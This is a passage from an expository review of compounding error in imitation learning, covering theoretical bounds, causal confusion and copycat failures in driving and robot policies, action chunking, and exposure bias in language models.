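The older bound is still correct. It assumes a fixed error rate per step as the task gets longer, whereas Foster and colleagues fix the number of recorded runs. A policy that errs independently on 1% of steps disagrees with the expert in 63% of 100-step runs and in practically all 1,000-step runs, so it would be easy to detect from the records. Errors can go undetected in n recorded runs only if they become rarer per step as the runs get longer or are concentrated in a few unusual runs.

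They also prove a limit on what expert queries can add. In a task with two situations, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, every method loses at least on the order of H/n, even if it can question the expert during training. So when the expert is deterministic, no interactive method can beat cloning on every problem, though one can still do better on particular problems. In one two-step example, the expert's first move is random in a complicated way, but the second step offers an easy correction. Cloning needs more runs as the first move gets more complicated, while DAgger can learn only the correction.

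These results depend on three assumptions. First, the learner's class of policies must contain the expert's policy. Second, the policy must share its parameters across steps, as a neural network does when it uses the same weights at every step. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with H, so the quadratic growth returns and expert queries can help. Third, the learner must see everything the expert acts on, so the theorem doesn't cover the hidden causes described in the previous section.

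An expert who acts partly at random is harder to imitate, because one mismatch no longer proves that a policy is wrong. The main term of the bound becomes √(σ² × log(|Π|/δ) / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward. Halving this term takes four times as many runs. If total reward has a fixed cap, the bound still doesn't grow with the horizon. But if every step earns up to a point, σ² can be as large as H², and the number of runs needed to keep the loss below a fixed number of points then grows as H² instead of H. Querying the expert doesn't prevent this. The growth falls to linear if no single deviation from the expert can raise or lower the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

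Foster and colleagues tested the theory by varying the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure has to walk, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. The experts were neural networks that chose actions deterministically. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert but started training from new random weights. The researchers scaled rewards so that the expert averaged about 1 at every horizon. In Walker2d, the gap between expert and imitator hardly changed with the horizon. In BeamRider, it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer runs contain more examples.

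The gap did grow in a language task, where a small transformer had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert's weights, rose with the horizon. In one Walker2d training run with the logarithmic loss, held-out loss tracked reward closely, unlike on Cowling's robot arm. These experiments confirm the theory in conditions designed to meet its main assumption, since an imitator with the expert's architecture can always represent the expert. They provide little evidence about how often real imitators meet that assumption.

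### When the model cannot represent the expert

In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), Song, Rohatgi and colleagues ran similar experiments without that safeguard. Their experts controlled a simulated walker, dog and humanoid with full knowledge of the simulation's state, while the imitators had only their last three observations. The horizon ranged from 50 to 450 steps. Even adjusted for task length and the imitator's prediction error, the shortfall from cloning grew strongly with the horizon, and the shortfall from DAgger grew less. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification (the learner's class doesn't contain the expert) may be a more fundamental source of error growth than a shortage of data. But these imitators lacked information, not just capacity, so the experiment can't separate growing errors from the effects of a hidden state.

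Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out the theory of misspecification in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They treat text generation as imitation, where the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the expert is the source of the text. They compare the model's distribution over entire texts with the source's using the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero if the two are identical. No model in a misspecified class reaches zero, so they ask how many times further from the source the trained model is than the best model in the class, even with unlimited data.

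For ordinary next-token training, this factor can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Suppose that every prompt has one correct answer and that training chooses between two models. Model A answers perfectly except on one prompt in 1,000, where it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1. Model B gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at one crucial point in every answer, so it gets half of all answers wrong. B's average penalty under the logarithmic loss is ln 2 = 0.69 per answer. A's is 0.001 × 100 × ln 10 = 0.23 if answers have 100 tokens, but 1.15 if they have 500. Training therefore picks A for the shorter answers but B, the much less accurate model, for the longer ones.

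Rohatgi and colleagues show that a statistical method, the ρ-estimator, can in principle avoid this growth and keep the factor constant at any length. It compares the probabilities that pairs of candidate models assign to whole texts and limits how much any one text can count, so Model A's rare disaster would no longer outweigh its 999 perfect answers. But the method has to search over pairs of models, which makes it impractical for large networks.

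Some adjustments to next-token training keep the factor roughly proportional to H even when the ordinary loss is unbounded, such as when a model gives zero probability to something the source does. But in the worst case, no method that fits each step with its own loss, including some interactive methods, can do better than that, however much data it has. The proof is rather artificial, though. It uses a separate policy for each step, and its best model is only 2⁻ᴴ away from the source, so even H times that distance is tiny. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave a stronger construction as an open question.

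For a simple family of language models with fixed features, no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of H, under a standard assumption from cryptography. This result does not rule out a factor like √H. When there are only two possible tokens, an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens as units can reduce the factor to about H/K, but its running time rises steeply with K. In this setting, the records contain enough information to prevent the growth, and the obstacle is the computation needed to extract it.

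### Continuous actions

The guarantees for cloning so far depend on how often the learner and the expert disagree. That measure works for discrete actions such as keystrokes and tokens, but a steering angle is a real number. A learner that predicts 3.141 degrees when the expert chose 3.142 counts as disagreeing, and this will happen at practically every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which the learner's error shrinks with more data, yet its expected rate of disagreement stays at 100%. A bound based on that rate is useless here, so the analysis has to consider whether small differences die out or grow.

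Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which small mistakes seem unlikely to grow. The effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially fast, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so its action changes gradually with the situation. The learner has recorded runs but no exact model of how the system responds to actions. The result applies to any method that returns a simple policy, meaning one that is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has the same random noise (if any) in every state. For each such method, they prove that there is a system of this kind in which the policy's error in use is at least on the order of 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's data, where H is the number of steps. This multiplier is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200, although the error eventually reaches a ceiling.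 The result covers reinforcement learning from the same records as well as cloning.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the records, because the relevant recorded runs contain only north–south movement, and in that direction the two systems and their experts behave alike. The systems differ in how they handle an east–west displacement. With one choice of constants, and once the learner copies the expert's north–south behavior, each step multiplies an east–west displacement by 1.5 + a in system A and by −0.875 + a in system B, where a is the strength of the learner's response to it. A's expert uses a = −1.5 and B's expert uses a = 0.875, so each cancels the displacement in one step. The learner can't determine from the records which system it is in, and the best single value for both is a = −0.3125. This gives factors of 1.1875 and −1.1875, so after 50 steps the displacement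 is more than 5,000 times its original size.

The initial displacement comes from another part of the task, where the expert's action follows a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems settle down when left alone. System A settles because movement in each direction affects the other, and copying the expert's north–south actions breaks this link. Imitation with no east–west response therefore makes system A unstable, and a displacement grows by half at every step.

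Simchowitz and colleagues ran simulations of a task built this way. As training went on, the cloned policy's validation loss fell, but its performance in use got worse. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system damped their effects.

A less simple policy can avoid this problem. If one of two responses would cancel a displacement, a policy with a clock or a memory can try them in turn. Another policy might choose between them at random at each step. It would soon find the right one, though in a few runs the displacement would get very large first. Two popular techniques in robotics have some of this flexibility. In action chunking, a policy predicts several actions and executes them before it observes the situation again. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and gradually removes the noise to produce an action, so its randomness can vary with the situation.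 In the simulations, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and executing chunks of 4 or 8 actions improved it further.

Broader data also help. If the expert's runs spread out in every direction around its usual path, for instance because someone adds noise to its actions, they include examples of how to respond to a displacement. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of a simple cloned policy then grows at most linearly with H. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a follow-up, studies chunking and broader data as remedies for the exponential growth.

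The practical success of chunking is weaker evidence of compounding error than it may seem. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that used the current observation and executed one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, chunking policies in 89.2%, and delayed policies in 94.0%.

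For smooth, deterministic systems, Lazzati and colleagues prove the same improved bound for chunking and delay. With chunks or delays of k steps, the worst-case growth in error over a task of H steps falls from 2ᴴ to (k + 1) to the power H/k. For H = 20 and k = 10, it falls from about a million to 121. Delay helps because fewer errors have accumulated by the time of an older observation, so it is more like the situations the expert faced. But some of the benefit is unrelated to growing errors. Human demonstrators pause, for example when they grip a drawer handle, and a policy that sees only the present can't tell how long it has already waited. In a harder task, hanging up a tool, delayed policies succeeded in 51.6% of attempts and chunking policies in 75.2%, so delay doesn't explain all of chunking's benefit.

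*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) trained policies on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations from scripted experts. Compounding error greatly affected the best number of actions to execute at once only when policies were trained on 100 demonstrations. Exponential growth of error is a real possibility in continuous control, but these results don't suggest it is the usual outcome.

The worst case is more severe for systems that are unstable without control, like a broom balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can grow as 2ᴴ for every method that learns only from the expert's records. This holds for any kind of policy, so memory, randomness and chunking no longer help. The proof needs a system with at least on the order of log H dimensions, because in one dimension a policy could still find the right response by trial and error. Widely spread demonstrations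 can still prevent this growth if the expert's control stabilizes the system. Without such demonstrations, the learner has to interact with the system or the expert.

### Which assumptions fit a language agent

These results are compatible because each holds something different fixed as the task gets longer.

| Result | Held fixed | Worst-case growth with horizon H |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Error rate per step in the expert's situations | Loss grows as H² |
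| Foster and colleagues, deterministic expert in the class | Number of recorded runs | Loss grows as H, or not at all if total reward is capped |
| Rohatgi and colleagues, expert outside the class | Distance from the expert to the best model | Squared distance of the trained model grows as H |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable system, simple policy | Error on the expert's data | Error grows exponentially, up to a ceiling |
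| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable system, any policy | Error on the expert's data | Error grows as 2ᴴ, up to a ceiling |

The worst case does not always occur. Walker2d has continuous actions, so the argument about disagreement applies to it, but Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error as the task got longer.

A language agent chooses tokens from a finite list, so it can match its expert exactly, and the exponential results don't carry over directly. Even when it outputs numbers, such as the coordinates of a click, a small error usually still hits the same button and has no further effect. A transformer also uses the same parameters at every step, as the favorable theorem requires.

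The agent is much less likely to meet the requirement that its class contain the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues mention that language models are commonly misspecified because a model of limited capacity has to represent something as complex as all the text on the internet, or because developers train a weaker student on a stronger teacher's output. Many language agents learn in this second way, from a stronger model's transcripts. Agents that learn from humans have the further problem that human experts know things that never appear on the screen. The closest match to these agents is therefore token prediction with an expert outside the class, where the worst case grows with H. The upper bounds there also cover tasks in which an environment responds to the actions. But H counts tokens, and an agent's run can easily contain tens of thousands. At that length the bound is almost uninformative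 unless the best available model is extremely close to the expert, so it can't predict how fast a real agent's errors will grow.

The bounds scale with R, which researchers often set to the value of completing the task, but an agent with write access to files and websites can lose far more than that, for example by deleting a customer database while tidying a folder. Recoverability also varies. A programmer can reverse a bad edit to code under version control with one command, so μ is small, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. If one wrong action can lose the full value of a run, μ is as large as R, and the classical guarantee for DAgger is no better than the quadratic one for cloning.

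## Experiments in games, robotics and driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a well-known example of causal confusion. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the first network brakes only if the light is already on, and the light comes on only when the car brakes, so the car never starts to brake. The second network has to rely on what is in front of the car, such as a pedestrian, and drives well.

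### Extra information that makes a policy worse

De Haan and colleagues built situations similar to this hypothetical example in five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, the researchers trained one set of policies on the normal input and another on the same input plus the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, the previous action was an extra number among the measurements, and the comparison policies got random noise in its place. In the Atari games, it was a digit printed on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

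All the policies predicted the expert's actions on held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. Policies given the normal input scored closer to the expert as the number of demonstrations grew. Those also given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, adding the previous action as a digit lowered both the prediction error and the score.

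In some tasks, more demonstrations closed the gap, which fits Spencer and colleagues' view that such cases are distribution shift. Where the gap stayed open, we can't tell from the experiments whether still more data, or data from a wider range of situations, would have closed it.

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose treats each input variable as either a cause of the expert's action or irrelevant to it. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs, and a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros, can represent each of them. A single network learns a policy for every mask. At each training step, a random mask sets some of the inputs to zero, and the network predicts the expert's action from the rest:

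π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

The next step is to find the right mask. One version of the method picks a mask, runs its policy for an episode and records the total reward. A linear regression on all the episodes so far gives each variable a weight wᵢ for how much it seems to help, and the method picks its next mask with probability proportional to exp(Σ wᵢGᵢ). In MountainCar and Hopper, this version found the true causes and dropped the previous action after tens of episodes. In the Atari games, where a single pixel means little, another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty numbers allow about a billion masks, but the regression has to estimate only one weight per number. In Pong and UpNDown, the chosen policies did as well as policies trained on compressed screens without the digit. In Enduro, they did better than the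 confused policy. De Haan and colleagues inspected the result for Pong and found that it had kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the digit.

The other version asks the expert what to do in situations where the policies for different masks disagree most. It worked in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger, but it did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for the game's reward.

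Both versions need something beyond the recordings. De Haan and colleagues also tried to find the causes from the MountainCar recordings alone, by measuring how much information each variable adds about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. The two true causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the misleading planted variable added 0.027. By this test, almost nothing influences the expert, and the planted variable matters most. The test fails because MountainCar is deterministic. The previous state and action already determine the present state, so the present state can't add information.

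Because the experimenters planted the misleading signal, these experiments show that a cloned policy will use such a signal if it has one, but not how often ordinary inputs contain one. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) tested a signal that ordinary inputs do contain, the scoreboard on the normal Pong screen. Policies trained with the scoreboard visible played poorly whether or not it was there during play, while policies trained with it hidden handled both kinds of screen. This is good evidence that the scoreboard caused the poor play, because nothing else changed.

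### A car with a record of its own path

For driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. The policies took as input the view from the car and an overhead drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version, the drawing also showed where the car had just been. Each policy drove ten times from each of eight new locations. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over temporarily, which counted as an intervention.

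| | Without position history | With position history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on held-out data | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The original gives no unit for the distance in the second row. It calls the loss in the first row a perplexity, but a perplexity can't be below 1, and the text describes a cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the expert's action. The results vary a lot between runs (the 6.49 collisions have a standard deviation of 5.72), but the same reversal appeared when Wang and colleagues drew the overhead view with north at the top instead of the direction of travel. With that view, history lowered the loss from 0.969 to 0.853 and raised collisions from 2.46 to 6.60.

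De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion. Wang and colleagues give a more general explanation, that behavior cloning overfits to the situations the expert encounters. The results in the table aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Adding a road map to the drawing also seemed to make driving a little worse (219 between interventions instead of 269), although a map contains no information about the car's earlier actions. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but it suggests that extra input can worsen performance for more than one reason.

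### The copycat problem

Even when a policy's input doesn't state the driver's last action, two consecutive video frames roughly reveal it by showing how the car is moving. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at a red light. Suppose the record contains 200 steps of braking, then 100 steps of accelerating after the light turns green. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong at only one of these steps, but a car controlled by that rule never starts to move. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. They expect it whenever an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can recover past actions from its input.

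Researchers trained policies to imitate experts in six simulated robot tasks, using pairs of consecutive observations as input. They then measured how well a separate small network could predict the next action of each clone and each expert from the previous nine actions alone. In all six tasks, the clone was easier to predict than its expert. For a simulated humanoid, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Across the tasks, clones that were more predictable relative to their experts also earned a smaller share of the expert's reward.

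This correlation has other possible explanations. Cloning tends to average out random variation in the expert's actions, which makes a clone more predictable without any copying, and a robot that has fallen over may repeat its actions because it can do nothing else. Individual runs are stronger evidence of copying. Some simulated cheetahs never moved from their resting position, and a two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

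One could simply remove every trace of the previous action from the input. But the previous and next actions are usually similar, so this would also remove much of what the policy needs. The remedy of Wen and colleagues is more selective. One part of the network encodes the observations as a code eₜ, and another part chooses the action aₜ from this code. During training, a third network, the adversary, guesses the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the code and the correct next action. Training rewards the encoder when the adversary guesses badly, so it increases

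H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ),

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains for someone who knows the code and the next action. While the car waits at the red light, the next action already gives away the previous one, so the encoder loses nothing by keeping that information. When the light turns green, the two actions differ, and the encoder has to hide that the car was braking. A further penalty limits how much information of any kind the code can carry. Wen and colleagues report significant improvements with this method, which needs only the recorded demonstrations.

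*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* presents a method that also works from recordings alone, but doesn't require anyone to know in advance which signal is misleading. A network first groups similar-looking parts of the screen, such as all the paddles or all the digits. During training, the method hides randomly chosen groups so that the policy can't depend on any single kind of object. The paper tests this on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the median score rose from 44.1% with plain cloning to 51.2%, and the mean rose from 73.2% to 105.6%. The average game score rose from 3.2 to 14.2 in Pong but fell from 292 to 181 in Asterix.

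A simpler technique that hides patches of the network's internal image, without regard to objects, reached a mean of 91.7%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from general protection against overfitting. The mask-based method of de Haan and colleagues did worse than plain cloning here (a median of 36.2%) when it couldn't choose among the masks by playing the games.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

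The main driving experiments date from 2018 to 2022, so they are weak evidence of how often current driving systems have these faults. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented fault, the inertia problem. In recorded driving, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later. A cloned policy that receives its own speed as input can therefore learn to apply no throttle when its speed is zero. Once the car stops, it may stay stopped, even on an open road.

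Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in the simulator CARLA. They counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, and most of the best overall results came from policies trained on only 10 hours. They argue that this happens because additional hours of recording mostly repeat the most common behavior and add few new situations.

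The policy needs the car's speed as an input, because a single image doesn't show whether the car should accelerate or brake to reach the right speed. Codevilla and colleagues kept this input and also trained the network to predict the speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visible cues such as traffic lights and clear road. Some cars still got stuck, but in a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, and only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

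*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that a method that speeds the car up to avoid inertia may cause collisions. Codevilla and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between two policies that differed only in their random training seed. One crashed more often, while the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. They estimate that success in dense traffic could change by up to 42% from one training run to another, so a comparison based on one or two runs is unreliable.

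A stalled car doesn't prove causal confusion, because a policy that hasn't mistaken an effect for a cause can still fail if it has seen too few examples. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) points out that each additional input, such as speed or the previous command, makes the training data sparser. More inputs create more combinations, so the car is more likely to meet one that is rare in the data. The finding that more hours of data made inertia worse counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which any additional data would help. The policies may still have lacked the right kind of data, such as many examples of cars pulling away in varied surroundings.

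Separating the two explanations requires changing the suspected signal while keeping everything else fixed, as in the Pong experiment with the scoreboard. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, did this for a driving model.

### Recorded drives and simulated drives

Human drivers rarely drift towards the curb, so recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. Early driving systems therefore added such examples. Codevilla and colleagues mention two methods: adding noise to the controls during recording, which forces the expert to correct the car, and using extra sensors, which can show the road as it would look from off the usual path. Wang and colleagues also added noise, then deleted the noisy actions so that the policy would learn only the corrections.

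Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a network on about 60 days of real driving. It received an overhead drawing of the road, the traffic lights, other road users and the car's own recent path, and it predicted where the car should go next. They noticed that such a network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the recent path showed the car already slowing down, in which case it would never stop on its own. They therefore removed the past path from half of the training examples. De Haan and colleagues later found that a similar random removal of inputs helped in MountainCar and Hopper, though less than choosing which inputs to mask by running the policy in the task.

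Bansal and colleagues also made artificial recovery examples. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a meter, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth path back. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road, so they added penalties for both. For some examples they switched off the imitation objective and trained only on the penalties and other objectives about the surroundings.

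Bansal and colleagues compared models in a simulator where the model's own actions moved the car. The plain imitator recovered from none of 20 starting positions with the car out of line, and the full model recovered from all of them. In another 20 scenarios, with a parked car in the way, the full model collided in 10% and the simpler models in about half. They also ran the full model in 20 scenarios with and without a stop sign in the drawing, and in another 20 with and without other vehicles. It behaved correctly every time. These tests are more direct evidence about causes than a good driving score, since they show that the stop sign itself made the car stop.

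On 10,000 examples from recorded drives, however, the plain imitator predicted the human's path more accurately than the full model did. Such a test, often called open-loop, keeps the car on the human's path, so it doesn't measure recovery. When Bansal and colleagues added displaced starting positions to the recorded test, the model trained only on real drives did worse than the one also trained on recovery examples. The original test was therefore misleading partly because of the situations it covered, not only because it used recordings.

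*Imitation Is Not Enough*, a later Waymo study by Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), used more than 100,000 miles of driving from San Francisco. A classifier ranked 10-second segments by how likely a planning system was to crash or nearly crash in them. Lu and colleagues compared behavior cloning with two methods that also train in simulation, where the model learns from the results of its own actions. One method uses only imitation, while the other combines cloning with reinforcement learning that penalizes the model for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The table shows the results for models trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A run counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

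| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The paper's main result is a reduction in failures of more than 38% between the second and third rows on the hardest segments. Compared with plain cloning, the reduction is 55%. On the full set of segments, however, the combined method did no better than imitation in simulation. Its cars also covered less distance, so some of the added safety may have come from driving more slowly.

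More data alone didn't help the cloned policy. When trained on 6.4 million ordinary segments, it failed in 9.74% of the hardest test segments, far more often than when trained on 400,000 difficult ones. This fits Codevilla and colleagues' view that large recordings add too few unusual situations.

The simulator introduced errors of its own because the other cars and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the model did. If the model drove more slowly than the human had, a recorded car might hit it from behind. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each of the two methods trained in simulation and found that 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of the imitation-only method's were collisions of this kind. A real driver would have braked in some of these cases, so the simulator probably overstated the combined method's failure rate.

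### Memory in robot policies

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (August 2026) reports that most imitation policies for robots still receive only the last one or two camera frames because of causal confusion. This limit makes it hard for the policies to copy their past actions, but it also keeps them from tracking how long they have been waiting or what they were about to do. The paper's main claim is that this missing memory explains much of the success of action chunking.

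The experiments used four simulated tasks: attaching a table leg, pushing a T-shaped block, inserting a gear and doing chores in a kitchen. Each policy took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before observing again. When the demonstrations came from humans, executing an intermediate number of actions worked best. The researchers then replaced the humans with automated experts whose choices depended only on information that the policy also had. With these demonstrations, executing a single action before observing again was best, or close to best.

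For the table leg, the scripted expert was also given a hidden memory. For example, it paused for up to 16 steps between stages and repeated its alignment movements a preset number of times. With this expert, executing several actions between observations was again an advantage. Policies that took a new observation after every action often got stuck aligning the leg repeatedly without inserting it, because the third alignment looks just like the first in two frames.

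This is another case of a hidden cause, here the expert's memory. Compounding error played a smaller part, except when demonstrations were scarce. In one test of the influence of compounding error, a person marked where each failed run had gone wrong, and the expert supplied corrections from that point, 40 in each of three rounds. The corrections reduced ordinary failures such as missed insertions. With the memoryless expert, they also shifted the best number of actions slightly towards one. With the expert that had memory, the best number didn't noticeably shift and the loops remained, because the corrections depended on the same hidden memory.

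The researchers made this comparison only on the table-leg task, and an earlier study of action chunking found a different result. On a tool-hanging task, its policies still did better with several actions at a time, although the expert was deterministic and had no hidden memory. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* offers two possible reasons but tests neither. The earlier study may have used too little data, or its selection of demonstrations may have mattered, since the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only the successful runs can leave actions that depend on facts about the run that a single observation doesn't show.

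A longer history should help if missing memory is the problem, and in these experiments it did. With 200 human demonstrations of the table-leg task, policies that saw two frames did best when they executed six actions at a time, while those that saw 16 or 20 frames did best with one or two. With 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with hidden memory, the best long-history policies succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. The gain is small, but executing fewer actions at a time also lets the robot react sooner when something goes wrong.

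These results are better than the copycat experiments would lead one to expect. One likely reason is the amount of data, because long histories helped more with 1,000 demonstrations than with 200. The network's design may also matter. In several tasks, the researchers used separate encoders for recent and older frames, and during training they sometimes blanked out the recent encoder's output so that the policy would learn to use the older frames. ChauffeurNet had instead blanked out the past to keep the policy from relying on it. The success rates don't show whether the new policies still copy their own earlier actions to some degree.

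The same paper describes two approaches in other work from 2025 and 2026. Some researchers give the policy many more raw frames, while others store a compressed memory or retrieve only the relevant moments. Researchers have begun to add such memory to vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. The paper argues that a brief summary may be enough to remember where an object is, but not to guide a delicate movement from one moment to the next.

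Its two tests on real robots required such movements. In one, a two-armed robot had to shake a single pill out of a bottle. Its best success rate was 75% with two frames, when it executed eight actions at a time, and 90% with eight frames, when it executed two at a time. In the other test, sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, the best rate rose from 80% to 85%. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for the 90% result runs from 70% to 97%. With 12 frames, the best rates fell back to 75% in both tasks. The researchers attribute this to longer histories requiring more data. In their simulations, training on more demonstrations did allow performance to keep improving up to a higher number of frames.

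## Experiments on error accumulation in language models

A language model that generates text reads back its own earlier tokens, but in training it was exposed only to text from its dataset. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that this mismatch could make errors accumulate quickly along a sequence. Other researchers named the mismatch exposure bias.

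Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which starts training with the true previous token and gradually shifts to mostly tokens the model generated. It improved results on several tasks, and they used it in an entry that won a 2015 image-captioning contest. But a better score is only indirect evidence of exposure bias, since a change to training can help for other reasons.

### Does generated text get worse as it goes on?

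Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that ordinary language-model training is a form of behavior cloning. By the classical bounds, a model's total error therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text if errors don't accumulate, and at worst with the square of the length if they do.

To measure how errors accumulate in a real model, Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 (117 million parameters) continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from 50-token prompts, up to a total of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as a proxy for the human writers. Total error grew with length at a rate they call near-quadratic. The model made 39% more errors than it would have without accumulation when it sampled its tokens, and 61% more when it always chose the most likely one. Always choosing the most likely token also made the text far more repetitive.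 Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is calculated from the average error on human text, so it reflects none of these extra errors.

The curve has the same shape as the worst case, but the error is much smaller. At 512 tokens, the upper bound is 512 times the lower bound, while GPT-2's total error was about 1.4 to 1.7 times the lower bound, depending on how it chose its tokens. Some of the excess over the lower bound may come from the model that stood in for the human writers, which had to judge text unlike anything in its own training.

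He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had already tested the idea more directly in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*). If a model's own text makes its later text worse, it should write better after a human opening than after one it wrote itself. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia, gave it openings of both kinds, and compared the quality of what came next. The two scores stayed within 1% of each other on all five automatic measures, and their ratio hardly changed as the opening grew from 20 to 60 words. Shuffling the words of the opening lowered the score by about 6% to 10%, which shows that the measure could detect damage, but even then the model soon went back to fairly good prose.

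These results conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues sampled every token, the method with the smallest excess in Arora and colleagues' data, and their openings were much shorter than 512 tokens. Open-ended prose can also still read well after an error, such as a wrong birthplace in an air marshal's biography, whereas one wrong figure in a calculation can make everything after it wrong.

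Exposure bias remains a concern for developers who train a small "student" reasoning model on transcripts from a larger "teacher". Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, compared a student's next-token predictions after its own reasoning with its predictions after the teacher's reasoning, and found that the two diverged more as the reasoning got longer. This is weak evidence of growing error, because the predictions would diverge as the two texts became more different, even if both texts were correct.

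### Success as a power of step accuracy

Suppose a task takes t steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. It then completes the whole task with probability pᵗ. Yann LeCun used an argument of this kind in 2023 in a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula and draw a more hopeful conclusion. Solving pᴴ = s for H gives the longest task that the model completes with probability s:

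H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Under this formula, a model with 99% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. But to succeed 99% of the time, a model with 99.9% step accuracy can take only about 10 steps.

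The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. If accuracy falls along the way, the formula overestimates the chance of success. It underestimates that chance for an agent that runs its code, sees an error message and fixes the bug.

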